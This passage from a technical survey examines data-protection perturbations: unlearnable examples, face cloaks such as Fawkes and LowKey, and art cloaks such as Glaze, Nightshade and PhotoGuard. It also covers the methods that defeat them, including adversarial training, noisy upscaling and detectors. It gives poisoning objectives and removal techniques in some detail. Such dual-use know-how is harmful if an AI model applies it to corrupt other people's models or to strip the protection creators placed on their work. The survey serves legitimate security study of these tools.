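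Adversarial training also weakens the shortcut, because it forces the network to ignore small changes. In Huang's own test, it restored accuracy to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responds with a third level of optimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_u\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_u}\ \max_{\|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\ \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta_u+\delta_a,\,y)$$

The owner's noise $\delta_u$ has to keep the loss low even after the trainer adds the change $\delta_a$ that raises it most. This method takes more than 15 GPU hours because every update of the noise has to account for an attack.

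Noise that survives adversarial training can still fail against other methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) that JPEG compression and purification with diffusion models defeat existing schemes that change images in only one way. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, so they can also remove the noise an owner has added. Their scheme, DUNE, combines pixel noise with a small colour shift for each class, because a filter that removes fine detail is less likely to remove a uniform colour shift.

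On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on DUNE's images had lower average accuracy across seven countermeasures than networks trained on images from 12 earlier schemes. DUNE also withstood two adaptive countermeasures, but its own designers designed both countermeasures, and many earlier defences passed their designers' tests before outsiders broke them.

Noise may need to survive compression even when nobody is trying to remove it, because many websites compress uploaded pictures. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes JPEG compression in the design of the noise. It uses one pattern per class, so that an owner can send the patterns to authorised users to subtract before training. Anyone else who obtains the patterns can also subtract them, so the images contain a watermark that identifies the owner.

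### Pretrained models

Most experiments on unlearnable examples train networks from random weights, but in practice people often start from a network already trained on other images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods on networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after further training on the altered data.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
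|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| Huang's noise | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Noise designed to survive adversarial training | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| BAIT, Li's method | 14.4% | 14.8% |

A pretrained network already has features that separate cats from dogs, so the noise is no longer the easiest thing to learn. Li and colleagues checked this by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on clean images fell as they replaced more layers.

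BAIT returns to a proper two-level problem. The inner level trains a pretrained surrogate on altered images with their correct labels. The outer level simulates the next few training steps, as MetaPoison does, and adjusts the noise for each class so that adding the "dog" noise to a picture of a cat makes the surrogate classify it as a dog. The noise then has to outweigh what the surrogate learned about cats in pretraining.

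BAIT works less well with more classes. On CIFAR-100, training on the altered data gave 21% to 28% accuracy, far above the 1% expected by chance, although training on clean data gave only 56% to 64%. BAIT may be even less effective against networks pretrained on much larger datasets.

### Can anyone guarantee that data are unlearnable?

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) look for a guarantee that holds for any training method. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given data distribution. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by comparing each image with similar ones and checking how often the labels disagree. They then alter the images, within a distortion limit, to raise this estimate.

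To test mixed data, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with half the images clean and half altered. The clean half alone gave 91.2% accuracy. Adding existing unlearnable examples raised it slightly, to 92.5%, but adding their own lowered it to 69.7%. This result is an exception to what Liu and colleagues describe as a basic property of unlearnable examples, that they can't reduce accuracy much when part of the data is clean.

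The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, their search never lowers the estimated Bayes error. They also prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of images grows, but their bound on its error is of little use for images. One part of the bound shrinks only if the width $\sigma$ of the comparison is small, but another part grows as $\sigma^{-d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, so this factor is about $10^{70}$ even at $\sigma=0.9$.

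The theorem also concerns the Bayes error of the altered images, whereas an owner cares about how well the trained model does on clean ones. Huang's noise makes the altered images extremely easy to classify, so their Bayes error must be close to zero, yet networks trained on them reach only about 20% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Data can therefore be unlearnable without a high Bayes error, and the theorem sets no limit on how accurate a model trained on the altered images can be on clean ones.

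## Can cloaked photographs stop face recognition?

A face-recognition system finds the face in a photograph, turns and scales it to a standard position, and crops away the rest. A neural network called a feature extractor then converts the face into a list of numbers, its features, which should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. To identify someone in a new photograph, the system searches a database of labelled faces for the closest features. Clearview AI, a private company, filled such a database with more than 3 billion photographs copied from websites without the subjects' knowledge.

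People can't control the pictures a security camera takes of them, but they can add a cloak to the photographs they publish. If the cloak changes the features stored under their name, a later, unaltered photograph may no longer match them. Two public tools, Fawkes and LowKey, work this way. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) classify both as attacks on the database of labelled faces.

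### How Fawkes makes a cloak

Fawkes moves the features of a person's photographs towards those of someone who looks very different:

1. Take a random group of people from a public collection of photographs and average each person's features.
2. For each of these people, measure the distance from the average to the closest of the user's photographs, and choose the person for whom this distance is largest.
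3. Pair each of the user's photographs $x$ with a random photograph $x_T$ of the chosen person.
4. Change $x$ so that its features approach those of $x_T$, while keeping the DSSIM between the original and the altered version below $\rho=0.007$.

Suppose Alice has two photographs. Their features are 5 and 9 away from Carl's average, and 7 and 8 away from Diana's. The smallest distance is 5 for Carl and 7 for Diana, so Fawkes chooses Diana.

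With $\Phi$ for the feature extractor, step 4 is the constrained problem

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{DSSIM}(x,\,x+\delta)<\rho$$

Shan and colleagues first considered pushing the features as far as possible from their original values. Using a target instead gives the search a direction and avoids extreme feature values, which a tracker (their word for whoever builds the recogniser) could spot as unusual.

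To see why this can work, imagine that a face has only one feature, which is about 2 for Alice, 3 for Bob and 10 for Diana. Cloaking moves Alice's published photographs to about 9. A new, unaltered photograph of Alice at 2.2 is then 0.8 away from Bob and 6.8 away from the photographs stored as Alice, so the system identifies her as Bob. Diana doesn't have to be in the database, but somebody else in it has to be closer to the real Alice than her cloaked photographs are. This is more likely in a large database. In one test, cloaks protected the user 68% of the time when the database contained two people, and more than 99% when it contained more than six.

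### Comparison with the Carlini-Wagner problem

Fawkes solves the constrained problem in penalty form:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{DSSIM}(x,\,x+\delta)-\rho\big)$$

It keeps pixels valid with Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution and runs Adam for 1,000 steps. The two terms have swapped roles, however.

| | Carlini-Wagner L2 attack | Fawkes |
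|---|---|---|
| Always pushed down | Squared L2 distortion | Distance to the target's features |
| Free beyond a threshold | The logit gap, once the label is wrong | The distortion, while DSSIM is below 0.007 |
| Weight | $c$, on the misclassification loss | $\lambda$, on excess distortion |
| Proof of success | The attacked model's label | The errors of a recogniser that someone else builds later |

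Fawkes has no label to change, so it uses its whole allowance to move the features as far as it can, much as a fixed-budget attack does. The feature distance is the same kind of term that the Poison Frogs attack minimises. The unpenalised allowance $\rho$ resembles the threshold $\tau$ in Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, except that their attack keeps lowering $\tau$ and Fawkes leaves $\rho$ fixed.

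The penalty is zero when the DSSIM is below $\rho$, so increasing $\lambda$ forces the DSSIM down to 0.007 but no further. Shan and colleagues write that the cloaked photograph becomes visually identical to the original as $\lambda$ grows without limit, but this is true only if people cannot see a change of that size.

### What the Fawkes tests found

In their tests, Shan and colleagues assume a tracker that collects public photographs of many people, cannot see private albums and makes no special effort to identify any one person. They accept that a tracker determined to find one individual could hire a private investigator. In the basic setting, every photograph of the user that the tracker finds is cloaked.

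Protection here means the share of new, uncloaked photographs of the user that the recogniser got wrong. It was 100% when the user and the tracker had the same feature extractor. With different extractors, an ordinary cloak moved the features much less. Computing the cloak on an adversarially trained extractor produces changes that transfer better. With these cloaks, protection was between 95% and 100% in all 32 combinations of extractors and datasets, and 100% against networks that the tracker trained from scratch.

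In a test on commercial services, the researchers uploaded 50 photographs of a co-author and tried to identify the same person in 32 others.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from an adversarially trained extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last column are impressive, but they come from a single face.

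A tracker may also find uncloaked photographs, for example in a newspaper or on a friend's page. Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the tracker's training photographs of the user were uncloaked. To counter this, the user can open a decoy account under another name and fill it with pictures of someone else, altered so that their features match the user's real ones. In the one-feature example, the decoy's pictures would have a feature value near 2, so a new photograph of Alice might match the decoy instead of her uncloaked photographs.

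Shan and colleagues report that a decoy gives over 80% protection even when half of the user's training photographs are uncloaked, provided the user knows which extractor the tracker uses. When they designed the decoy for four possible extractors, average protection stayed above 65% as long as less than 31% of the photographs were uncloaked.

Blurring, noise and JPEG compression did not defeat the cloaks without also making the recogniser much worse at identifying everyone else. A tracker using a feature extractor with far more thorough adversarial training cut protection to 64%. Raising the DSSIM limit above 0.01 restored protection to 100%, but users would have to know to do this before publishing their photographs.

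### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, designed their tool for systems that search a large database with a fixed extractor. LowKey has no target person. It pushes the features away from where they started, and apart from a scaling factor it solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\big\|_2^2+\big\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\big\|_2^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

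Here $f_1$ to $f_n$ are feature extractors, $A$ finds, aligns and crops the face, and $G$ blurs the picture slightly. LowKey takes 50 gradient-sign steps on this objective.

The sum covers four extractors because a cloak made for one often fails on another. When cloaks were made with a single extractor, some other extractors still found the right person among their 50 closest matches up to 53% of the time. With cloaks made using all four extractors, the rate fell to between 2.4% and 4.2% on four smaller extractors that LowKey had not used.

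The blurred copy stops the cloak from relying on very fine patterns. When Cherepanova and colleagues blurred the photographs before matching, the closest match was right 13% to 23% of the time for cloaks made without the blur term and at most 1% of the time for cloaks made with it.

The LPIPS term penalises every visible change, whereas Fawkes allows changes up to a threshold without penalty. The term also sets no upper limit on the change, so some photographs change more than others.

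To test the tool, Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked the photographs of 100 of the 530 celebrities in the database. For the Amazon test, they also added a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service still recognised the cloaked celebrities in new photographs.

| Cloak | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest matches | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
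| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The middle column matters because police often work from a list of suspects. By that measure, Fawkes gave almost no protection, although it had a perfect score in the test with one co-author.

LowKey was weaker on full-size photographs. In a test with ten people, Amazon's system still listed the right person among its 50 closest matches 32.5% of the time, even at LowKey's strongest setting. The cloaks are also visible, mostly as spots and changes in skin texture. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.08 made them fainter, but Amazon's success rate on the original test rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that fooling the best systems without visible changes may be impossible, and they warn that a specially designed system might get around LowKey.

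### Oriole: cloaking the new photograph too

*Oriole* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a tracker can use Fawkes to identify Fawkes users. The tracker obtains some uncloaked photographs of a user and runs Fawkes on each of them with 20 different target people. It then trains a recogniser to label all these cloaked versions with the user's name. When a new photograph arrives, the tracker cloaks that as well before trying to identify it. This moves the photograph's features towards those of one of the 20 targets, which the recogniser has learned to label as this user.

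Across four recognisers, accuracy on the user's photographs was 11% to 21% with Fawkes alone and 71% to 88% with Oriole. Oriole's result is weaker than these figures suggest, because the tracker needed clean photographs of the user (50 in the main experiment). Ordinary training and testing on clean photographs gave 96% to 98% accuracy, and Fawkes had already failed in its own tests when even a modest share of the photographs were clean.

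Oriole's main advantage is against decoy accounts. A decoy makes the recogniser mislabel the user's real features, but Oriole moves each new photograph away from those features before matching it. Chen and colleagues argue that no number of decoys would help against Oriole, although they report no experiment on this.

They also cloaked 54 photographs of more than 3 million pixels each, using the Fawkes DSSIM limit of 0.007. The cloaks added visible wrinkles, shadows and purple spots to the faces. Evidently, a limit that hides changes in small pictures doesn't always hide them in large ones.

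### The recogniser moves second

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) object that no cloak of this kind can be updated once someone else has saved the photograph. Suppose Alice publishes a photograph in 2020 with a cloak that fools every recogniser of that year, and a tracker saves a copy. If someone invents a recogniser in 2021 that the cloak doesn't fool, the tracker can run it on the saved copy.

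Alice can put a better cloak on her next photograph, but the tracker can ignore it and keep using the old one, since a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A cloak therefore fails if, at any time over many years, the tracker gets a recogniser that resists the cloaks already in its collection. The tracker can also download the cloaking tool, but Alice can't test her cloak on the tracker's private system. As with unlearnable examples, Alice has to act before the model is finished, whereas in an ordinary attack the attacker responds to a finished model.

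Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two strategies for the tracker, using photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they cloaked all of one celebrity's photographs in the tracker's database, and they averaged the results over 20 celebrities.

One strategy is to train on cloaked images. The researchers ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of 265 other people, then trained an extractor to give the cloaked and clean versions the same identity. Before this training, the extractor misidentified cloak users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. Afterwards, it made no more errors on cloak users than on anyone else. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the cloaks don't change in response to the new model.

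The tracker can also learn to detect cloaks. A detector trained on pictures of 25 people caught 99.8% of both the strongest Fawkes cloaks and the LowKey cloaks in pictures of 20 other people, with very few false alarms. The tracker could then discard the cloaked photographs and keep any clean ones.

The other strategy is to wait for newer face-recognition models. The first public version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, fooled only the extractor it was designed for, which may explain its poor results in the LowKey tests. An April 2021 update also fooled several older extractors, but it failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model from March 2021. LowKey fooled MagFace, but when the researchers adapted CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, to faces, it misidentified LowKey users only 16% of the time.

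The evidence for waiting is less direct than the argument suggests, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update that it resisted, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The results show that cloaks fail on unfamiliar models, which may not be newer than the cloaks. A separate experiment with ordinary photographs tests the effect of time better. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made adversarial examples that reduced the top-five accuracy of four leading 2015 models to zero, meaning that the correct label was never among a model's top five guesses. On the same images, a model from December 2015 scored 36% and one from October 2020 scored 86%.

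A tracker can avoid a robust model's slight loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs by running its most accurate model first and using the robust one only when the first finds no close match. With MagFace as the main model, this approach was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and still resisted the cloaks. Fewer than 2% of clean photographs went through both models.

Even a perfect cloak would come too late for most people, because they already have uncloaked photographs online. In the one-feature example, one uncloaked picture of Alice at 2.1 would be closer to her new picture than Bob is. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one uncloaked photograph was enough to break the tools they tested. A tracker could also rely only on pictures published before cloaking tools existed.

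Some details of the experiments helped the tracker, such as the carefully selected photographs and the single cloak user in each trial. The user benefited because all the faces were already aligned, so the cloaks didn't have to survive an unknown cropping step, and because only the closest match counted as recognition.

### Is temporary protection worth having?

Shan and colleagues, who developed Fawkes, had conceded much of this in 2020. They wrote that a future workaround could expose photographs cloaked today, and that they did not consider Fawkes future-proof. That year, co-author Ben Zhao told their department's news service, UChicago CS, that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would matter in the long run.

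Some kind of countermeasure soon appeared. In *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), co-author Emily Wenger said that Microsoft's service had suddenly stopped being fooled by some cloaked images, and that the team did not know why. The team released an update that worked again, and Wenger called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race".

Radiya-Dixit's paper, published shortly afterwards, argues that this is not an arms race, because an update does not protect photographs that a tracker has already collected. The new version of Fawkes, used alone, could completely fool one extractor. When a user had cloaked half of their photographs with the old version and half with the new one, the same extractor made errors only 6% of the time.

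The remaining disagreement is partly about what people would do without the tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that the tools will lead cautious people to publish photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and they favour legislation instead. Wenger argued in an interview published by UChicago CS that companies will exploit gaps in any law, and that tools like Fawkes give people some power in the meantime. For someone who would publish the photographs anyway, a cloak that works for a year is better than none, provided they don't rely on it.

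The survey by Wenger and colleagues limits the claim to large-scale systems that don't single anyone out. This excludes a private investigator looking for one person, but not a company that later adopts a better extractor. The company would apply that extractor to everyone in its database at once, whether or not it knows that some of them used cloaks.

Fawkes is still available. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* reports that it had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022 and that it is unclear whether the tool works on newer systems.

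### Tests from 2026

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examines how researchers have tested thirteen face-privacy methods since 2021. Many of the newer tests shrink the whole photograph to the size the recogniser accepts, or crop it roughly around the face. A real system also aligns the face, so its recogniser receives different pixels than in the test.

They put the same altered photographs through both procedures and counted how many no longer matched their clean originals. With proper alignment, the success rate of a standard attack that adds momentum to the iterative gradient sign method fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. The rate for their own earlier method fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer recognisers that neither attack had used, the standard attack lost at least 90% of its apparent protection and their own method lost 20% to 69%.

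The main cause was resampling rather than cropping. Alignment samples the face about 1.28 times as finely as shrinking the whole picture does, and a fine pattern designed for one pixel grid weakens on another. Parlayıcı and colleagues largely fixed this by including the alignment step in the optimisation, which raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on the newer recognisers and a commercial system. LowKey had already included alignment in 2021, but later methods left it out.

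They also found that ten of the thirteen methods use thresholds that are too low for whole photographs. A threshold is the similarity score above which two faces count as a match, and these methods use the same four, one for each of four recognisers. The thresholds should accept a wrong person 1% of the time, but on whole photographs they do so 2.3% to 5.4% of the time. Papers that use them therefore report success rates that are too low for avoiding a match with oneself and too high for passing as someone else.

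*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) examined what a tracker could do with stolen features. It extracted features from photographs cloaked by Fawkes at its medium setting, then generated new faces from those features. One small recogniser, MobileFace, still often accepted the generated faces as the original person, so the cloaked features must have kept a good deal of information about the real face.

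Better alignment greatly improves cloaking against existing recognisers, but a tracker that stores the photographs can still retrain on the new cloaks or wait for a model that resists them.

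## Can cloaked images stop image generators from copying or editing them?

Anyone can teach an image generator to imitate a particular artist by training it further on a few of the artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) write in *Glaze* that 20 pieces can be enough and that the process takes less than 20 minutes on a low-end graphics card. Generators can also alter existing photographs, for example to show someone in a place they have never been. Several tools try to prevent such uses by slightly changing pictures before their owners publish them. The best known are Glaze and Nightshade, which together had almost nine million downloads by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

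### How a generator learns an artist's style

Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, works with compressed pictures. An encoder $\Phi$ turns a picture $x$ into features, and a decoder turns features back into a picture. Between the two is a network that learns to remove noise. Training mixes random noise $u$ into the features, and the network, with weights $\theta$, has to predict that noise from the mixture and the picture's caption $s$. Its loss is

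$$\ell_{\mathrm{ft}}(x;\theta)=\big\|\hat u_\theta\big(a\,\Phi(x)+b\,u,\ s\big)-u\big\|_2^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how noisy the mixture is. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

Fine-tuning lowers the same loss on the artist's pictures, with the artist's name in every caption, so the network learns to associate the name with the features these pictures share. A cloak can interfere by shifting those features to misleading values or by changing the errors the network learns from.

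### Glaze: changing only the style

Several researchers behind the face-cloaking tool Fawkes also developed Glaze. When they adapted Fawkes to art, they moved each painting's features towards those of a random painting by another artist. Artists rated this protection successful only 41.0% of the time, and adapted versions of LowKey and PhotoGuard (a tool against editing) did worse.

Shan and colleagues attribute the failure to what the features describe. A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, but a generator's also describe objects, positions and colours, because it has to rebuild a whole picture from them. A cloak that targets an unrelated painting uses most of its allowed change to alter the features for objects, positions and colours.

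For example, suppose a painting has one style feature and nine content features, and another artist's painting differs from it by 6 in style and by 4 in each content feature. The distance between them is √(36 + 9 × 16) = 13.4. If the cloak can shift the features by a total of 3 and moves them straight towards the other painting, it changes the style by 3 × 6/13.4 = 1.3. If the other painting differed only in style, the cloak would change the style by the full 3.

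Glaze creates such a target for every artwork:

1. Choose a target style $T$, such as Van Gogh's oil paintings, that differs clearly from the artist's own.
2. Use an image generator to make a copy $\Omega(x,T)$ of the artwork in that style, with the same subject and layout.
3. Move the original's features towards those of the copy, while keeping the visible change below a limit $p$.

Step 3 is the constrained problem

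$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\,\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)<p$$

and Glaze solves it in penalty form:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)-p\big)$$

This is the Fawkes objective with LPIPS instead of DSSIM and a restyled copy instead of another person's photograph. With $p=0.05$ and 500 steps of Adam, cloaking a picture took an average of 1.2 minutes on a graphics card.

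### What the surveyed artists thought

No program can determine for certain whether a picture captures someone's style, so Shan and colleagues relied mainly on artists' judgements. They fine-tuned generators on the work of four living professionals, who supplied unpublished pieces, and nine historical painters. Raters saw four imitations beside four originals and scored the protection on a five-point scale, where the top two scores counted as success. The first survey had 1,156 artists, 151 of whom also completed a longer follow-up on harder cases. Each artist rated a random selection of the tests, and each test had at least ten raters.

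| Test, using Stable Diffusion unless stated | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% |
| Glaze, $p=0.05$ | 93.3% |
| Glaze, $p=0.2$ | 96.1% |
| A commercial imitation service | Over 92% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures cloaked | 87.2% |
| Noise or compression before fine-tuning, clean-up afterwards | Over 85% |
| Generator first trained to ignore cloaks | Over 88% |

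The often-quoted 93% is therefore a share of ratings of a few artists' imitated work, not the share of participating artists whom Glaze protected. In the same survey, more than 92% of artists were willing to post cloaked pictures on their own websites at $p=0.05$, and about a third were still willing at $p=0.2$, where the change is plainly visible.

Raters also counted an imitation as a failure if it was simply a bad picture. This explains much of the result for added noise, since a generator that learns from noisy pictures produces noisy pictures. Shan and colleagues tried to repair the generated pictures with denoising and upscaling tools, but the only clean-up they tried on the cloaked art before fine-tuning was a smoothing filter, which did not work. Later researchers cleaned cloaked art with generative models before fine-tuning and got very different results.

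### Tools against editing, personal copies and unlicensed training

Three other tools use the same ingredients for different purposes.

| Tool | What it tries to prevent | Objective for the change $\delta$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Editing a picture | $\min\ \lVert\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$ | L∞ |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Fine-tuning on a person's photographs | $\max\ \ell_{\mathrm{ft}}(x+\delta;\theta)$ as $\theta$ is fine-tuned | L∞ |
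| Nightshade | Training on pictures without permission | $\min\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\Phi(x_A)\big)$ | Visible change |

PhotoGuard pushes a picture's encoded features towards zero, so an editing program gets little information about what the picture shows and edits it wrongly. Another version attacks the whole editing process instead of only the encoder.

DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of one subject. Anti-DreamBooth alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate generator and running PGD steps that raise its loss on the protected photographs. Huang's unlearnable examples instead lower the training loss.

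Nightshade corrupts a concept instead of hiding a style. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, give the example of a dog picture whose features are moved towards those of a generated cat picture. The picture still looks like a dog and keeps its caption, so this is a clean-label attack, much like Poison Frogs. A model that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw something else when a user asks for a dog. A few dozen can be enough to distort a concept, because many concepts have few pictures even in huge datasets. The damage can also spread to related words such as "puppy" and "wolf".

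### Removing a cloak before fine-tuning

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, another tool for artists. They used readily available methods to process protected work by ten artists, then fine-tuned a generator on the results. The most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then uses a generative model to restore the detail.

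Raters compared the imitations with ones from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work, with five people judging each comparison. If the cloak had no remaining effect, they should prefer each imitation about half the time. With noisy upscaling, they preferred the imitation based on protected art in a median of more than 40% of comparisons for each tool. A typical artist therefore kept only a little protection, although some artists' cloaks may have held up better than the median shows.

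The Glaze Project, which maintains the tool, confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2. It objected that the method also discards part of the art, because the generative model replaces many original pixels with guesses. In its first tests, faces, detailed textures and high-contrast pictures suffered most. But those tests used the team's own version of the method, and the team later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures. It released Glaze 2.1 with stronger protection.

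Smooth, flat-coloured styles such as cartoons lose the least detail when a cloak is removed, so they are the easiest to copy. They are also awkward to protect more heavily, since Nightshade's developers warn that its changes are more visible on such pictures (MediaNama, 2024).

### Detecting protected pictures

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the protection tools being available for anyone to download. A trainer can run a tool on ordinary pictures, collect examples of what it adds, and teach a network to recognise the pattern. The network can then flag protected pictures, estimate the added pattern and remove it. LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade and flagged no unprotected ones. A single model could recognise the changes made by several tools.

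Martin and colleagues offer a likely reason. They found that the changes Glaze and Nightshade make to a picture are regular and closely follow its content, unlike random noise. Applying one tool after the other made the pattern easier to detect.

Nightshade can still help artists when it is detected, because a company that discards every flagged picture to avoid the poison also stops training on the work of artists who did not want to be included. But someone who wants to imitate a particular artist has no reason to discard the pictures and will try to remove the pattern instead.

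### Protection against a different model

The owner of a picture has to compute the change on a surrogate model, without knowing which generator someone will use later. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined this mismatch for six protections against editing, including PhotoGuard, by rebuilding the protected pictures with a different kind of model from the surrogate and then editing them.

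Across 2,100 editing tasks, the results were closer to edits of the clean pictures, with PSNR, a measure of similarity, rising by 3 to 6 decibels. Each 3-decibel rise halves the mean squared difference, so it fell to between a half and a quarter of its previous value. A second measure, which compares the features of whole sets of pictures, improved by 50% to 70%.

Zhao and colleagues point out that if a cloak fails to transfer to another generator, that generator can rebuild the picture without the cloak. Every editor can then work on the rebuilt picture, including the editor the cloak was designed to stop. In attacks on classifiers, a failure to transfer only means that the adversarial example has no effect on the other classifier.

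A copier may be able to get around a cloak without rebuilding anything, by using a different generator. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, protected photographs using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned other generators on them. Their face score combines how often the generated pictures contain a face with how closely it matches the real person, so a low score means good protection. On SDXL, a larger and newer relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score was 0.662 for unprotected photographs, 0.687 for PhotoGuard and 0.693 for Anti-DreamBooth, so neither tool had any protective effect. Both still helped on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is more similar to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

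### A stronger cloak, and what removes it

Park and colleagues also designed a new protection. Let $r=\hat u_\theta-u$ be the network's error in predicting the noise, so that the fine-tuning loss is $\|r\|_2^2$. Anti-DreamBooth makes this error larger in any direction. The new method computes the error $r_t$ for one fixed target picture and pushes the errors of all protected pictures the same way:

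$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{r\cdot r_t}{\|r_t\|_2}$$

Suppose an error has two components. Two pictures with errors of (0, 5) and (0, −5) each have a loss of 25, but the errors point in opposite directions, so the generator learns no consistent mistake. Errors of (4, 0) on both pictures give a lower loss of 16 each, but the generator learns the same mistake from both.

The experiments fit this explanation. Raising the error in no fixed direction increased its average length from 40.5 to 57.4 but lowered the face score only from 0.406 to 0.346. The new objective increased the length less, to 52.1, but lowered the score much more, to 0.069.

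Running PGD on this objective for every photograph is slow, so Park and colleagues trained a diffusion model, PDM, to produce the changes directly. PDM takes about one second per photograph, compared with 92 seconds for Anti-DreamBooth and 28 minutes for MetaCloak, which computes its changes under random transformations. They limited every method's changes to 12/255 under L∞ and cloaked photographs of ten people before fine-tuning on them. The table gives the face scores.

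| Processing before fine-tuning | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Rebuilding with a general image model | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

Ordinary JPEG compression removed nearly all of PhotoGuard's and Anti-DreamBooth's protection, while PDM kept most of its own. After noisy upscaling, photographs protected by any of the methods had no useful advantage over unprotected ones. The results for artworks were similar. Unprotected art had a style-similarity score of 0.402 after noisy upscaling, and art protected by PDM had 0.400. Park and colleagues did not test Glaze or Nightshade, so their experiment doesn't show how the latest versions of those tools would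 perform.

PDM could include generative removal in its training, but Park and colleagues leave open whether its protection would then survive removal. Removal methods could improve too. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that general-purpose image models can remove many protections without special training, and that larger models do it better.

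### Does protection survive everyday editing?

Most people who alter a picture are not trying to defeat a cloak, so Tang and Bharati (2026) tested in *PREEMPT* how well protections survive ordinary changes such as compression, blurring and cropping, as well as up to four successive edits by an image model. They conclude that ordinary changes leave protection largely intact and that most of the loss occurs with the first edit to the picture's content.

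The conclusion about routine changes and the JPEG results above seem to conflict because the tests measured different things. Tang and Bharati compared the features of the compressed picture with those of the clean original and found that they still differed. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the compressed pictures, which is a more direct test of whether the generator can still learn from them.

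The conclusion about edits is also hard to accept as stated. *PREEMPT* measures how similar an edited picture is to the original, divides this by the similarity before editing, and counts a fall in this "survival ratio" as lost protection. But a protection that works also lowers the similarity, because it makes edits go wrong. After one edit, the average similarity of pictures protected by a method called AdvDM fell from 0.872 to 0.270, a survival ratio of 0.31. Even unprotected pictures, which had no protection to lose, had a ratio of only 0.73.

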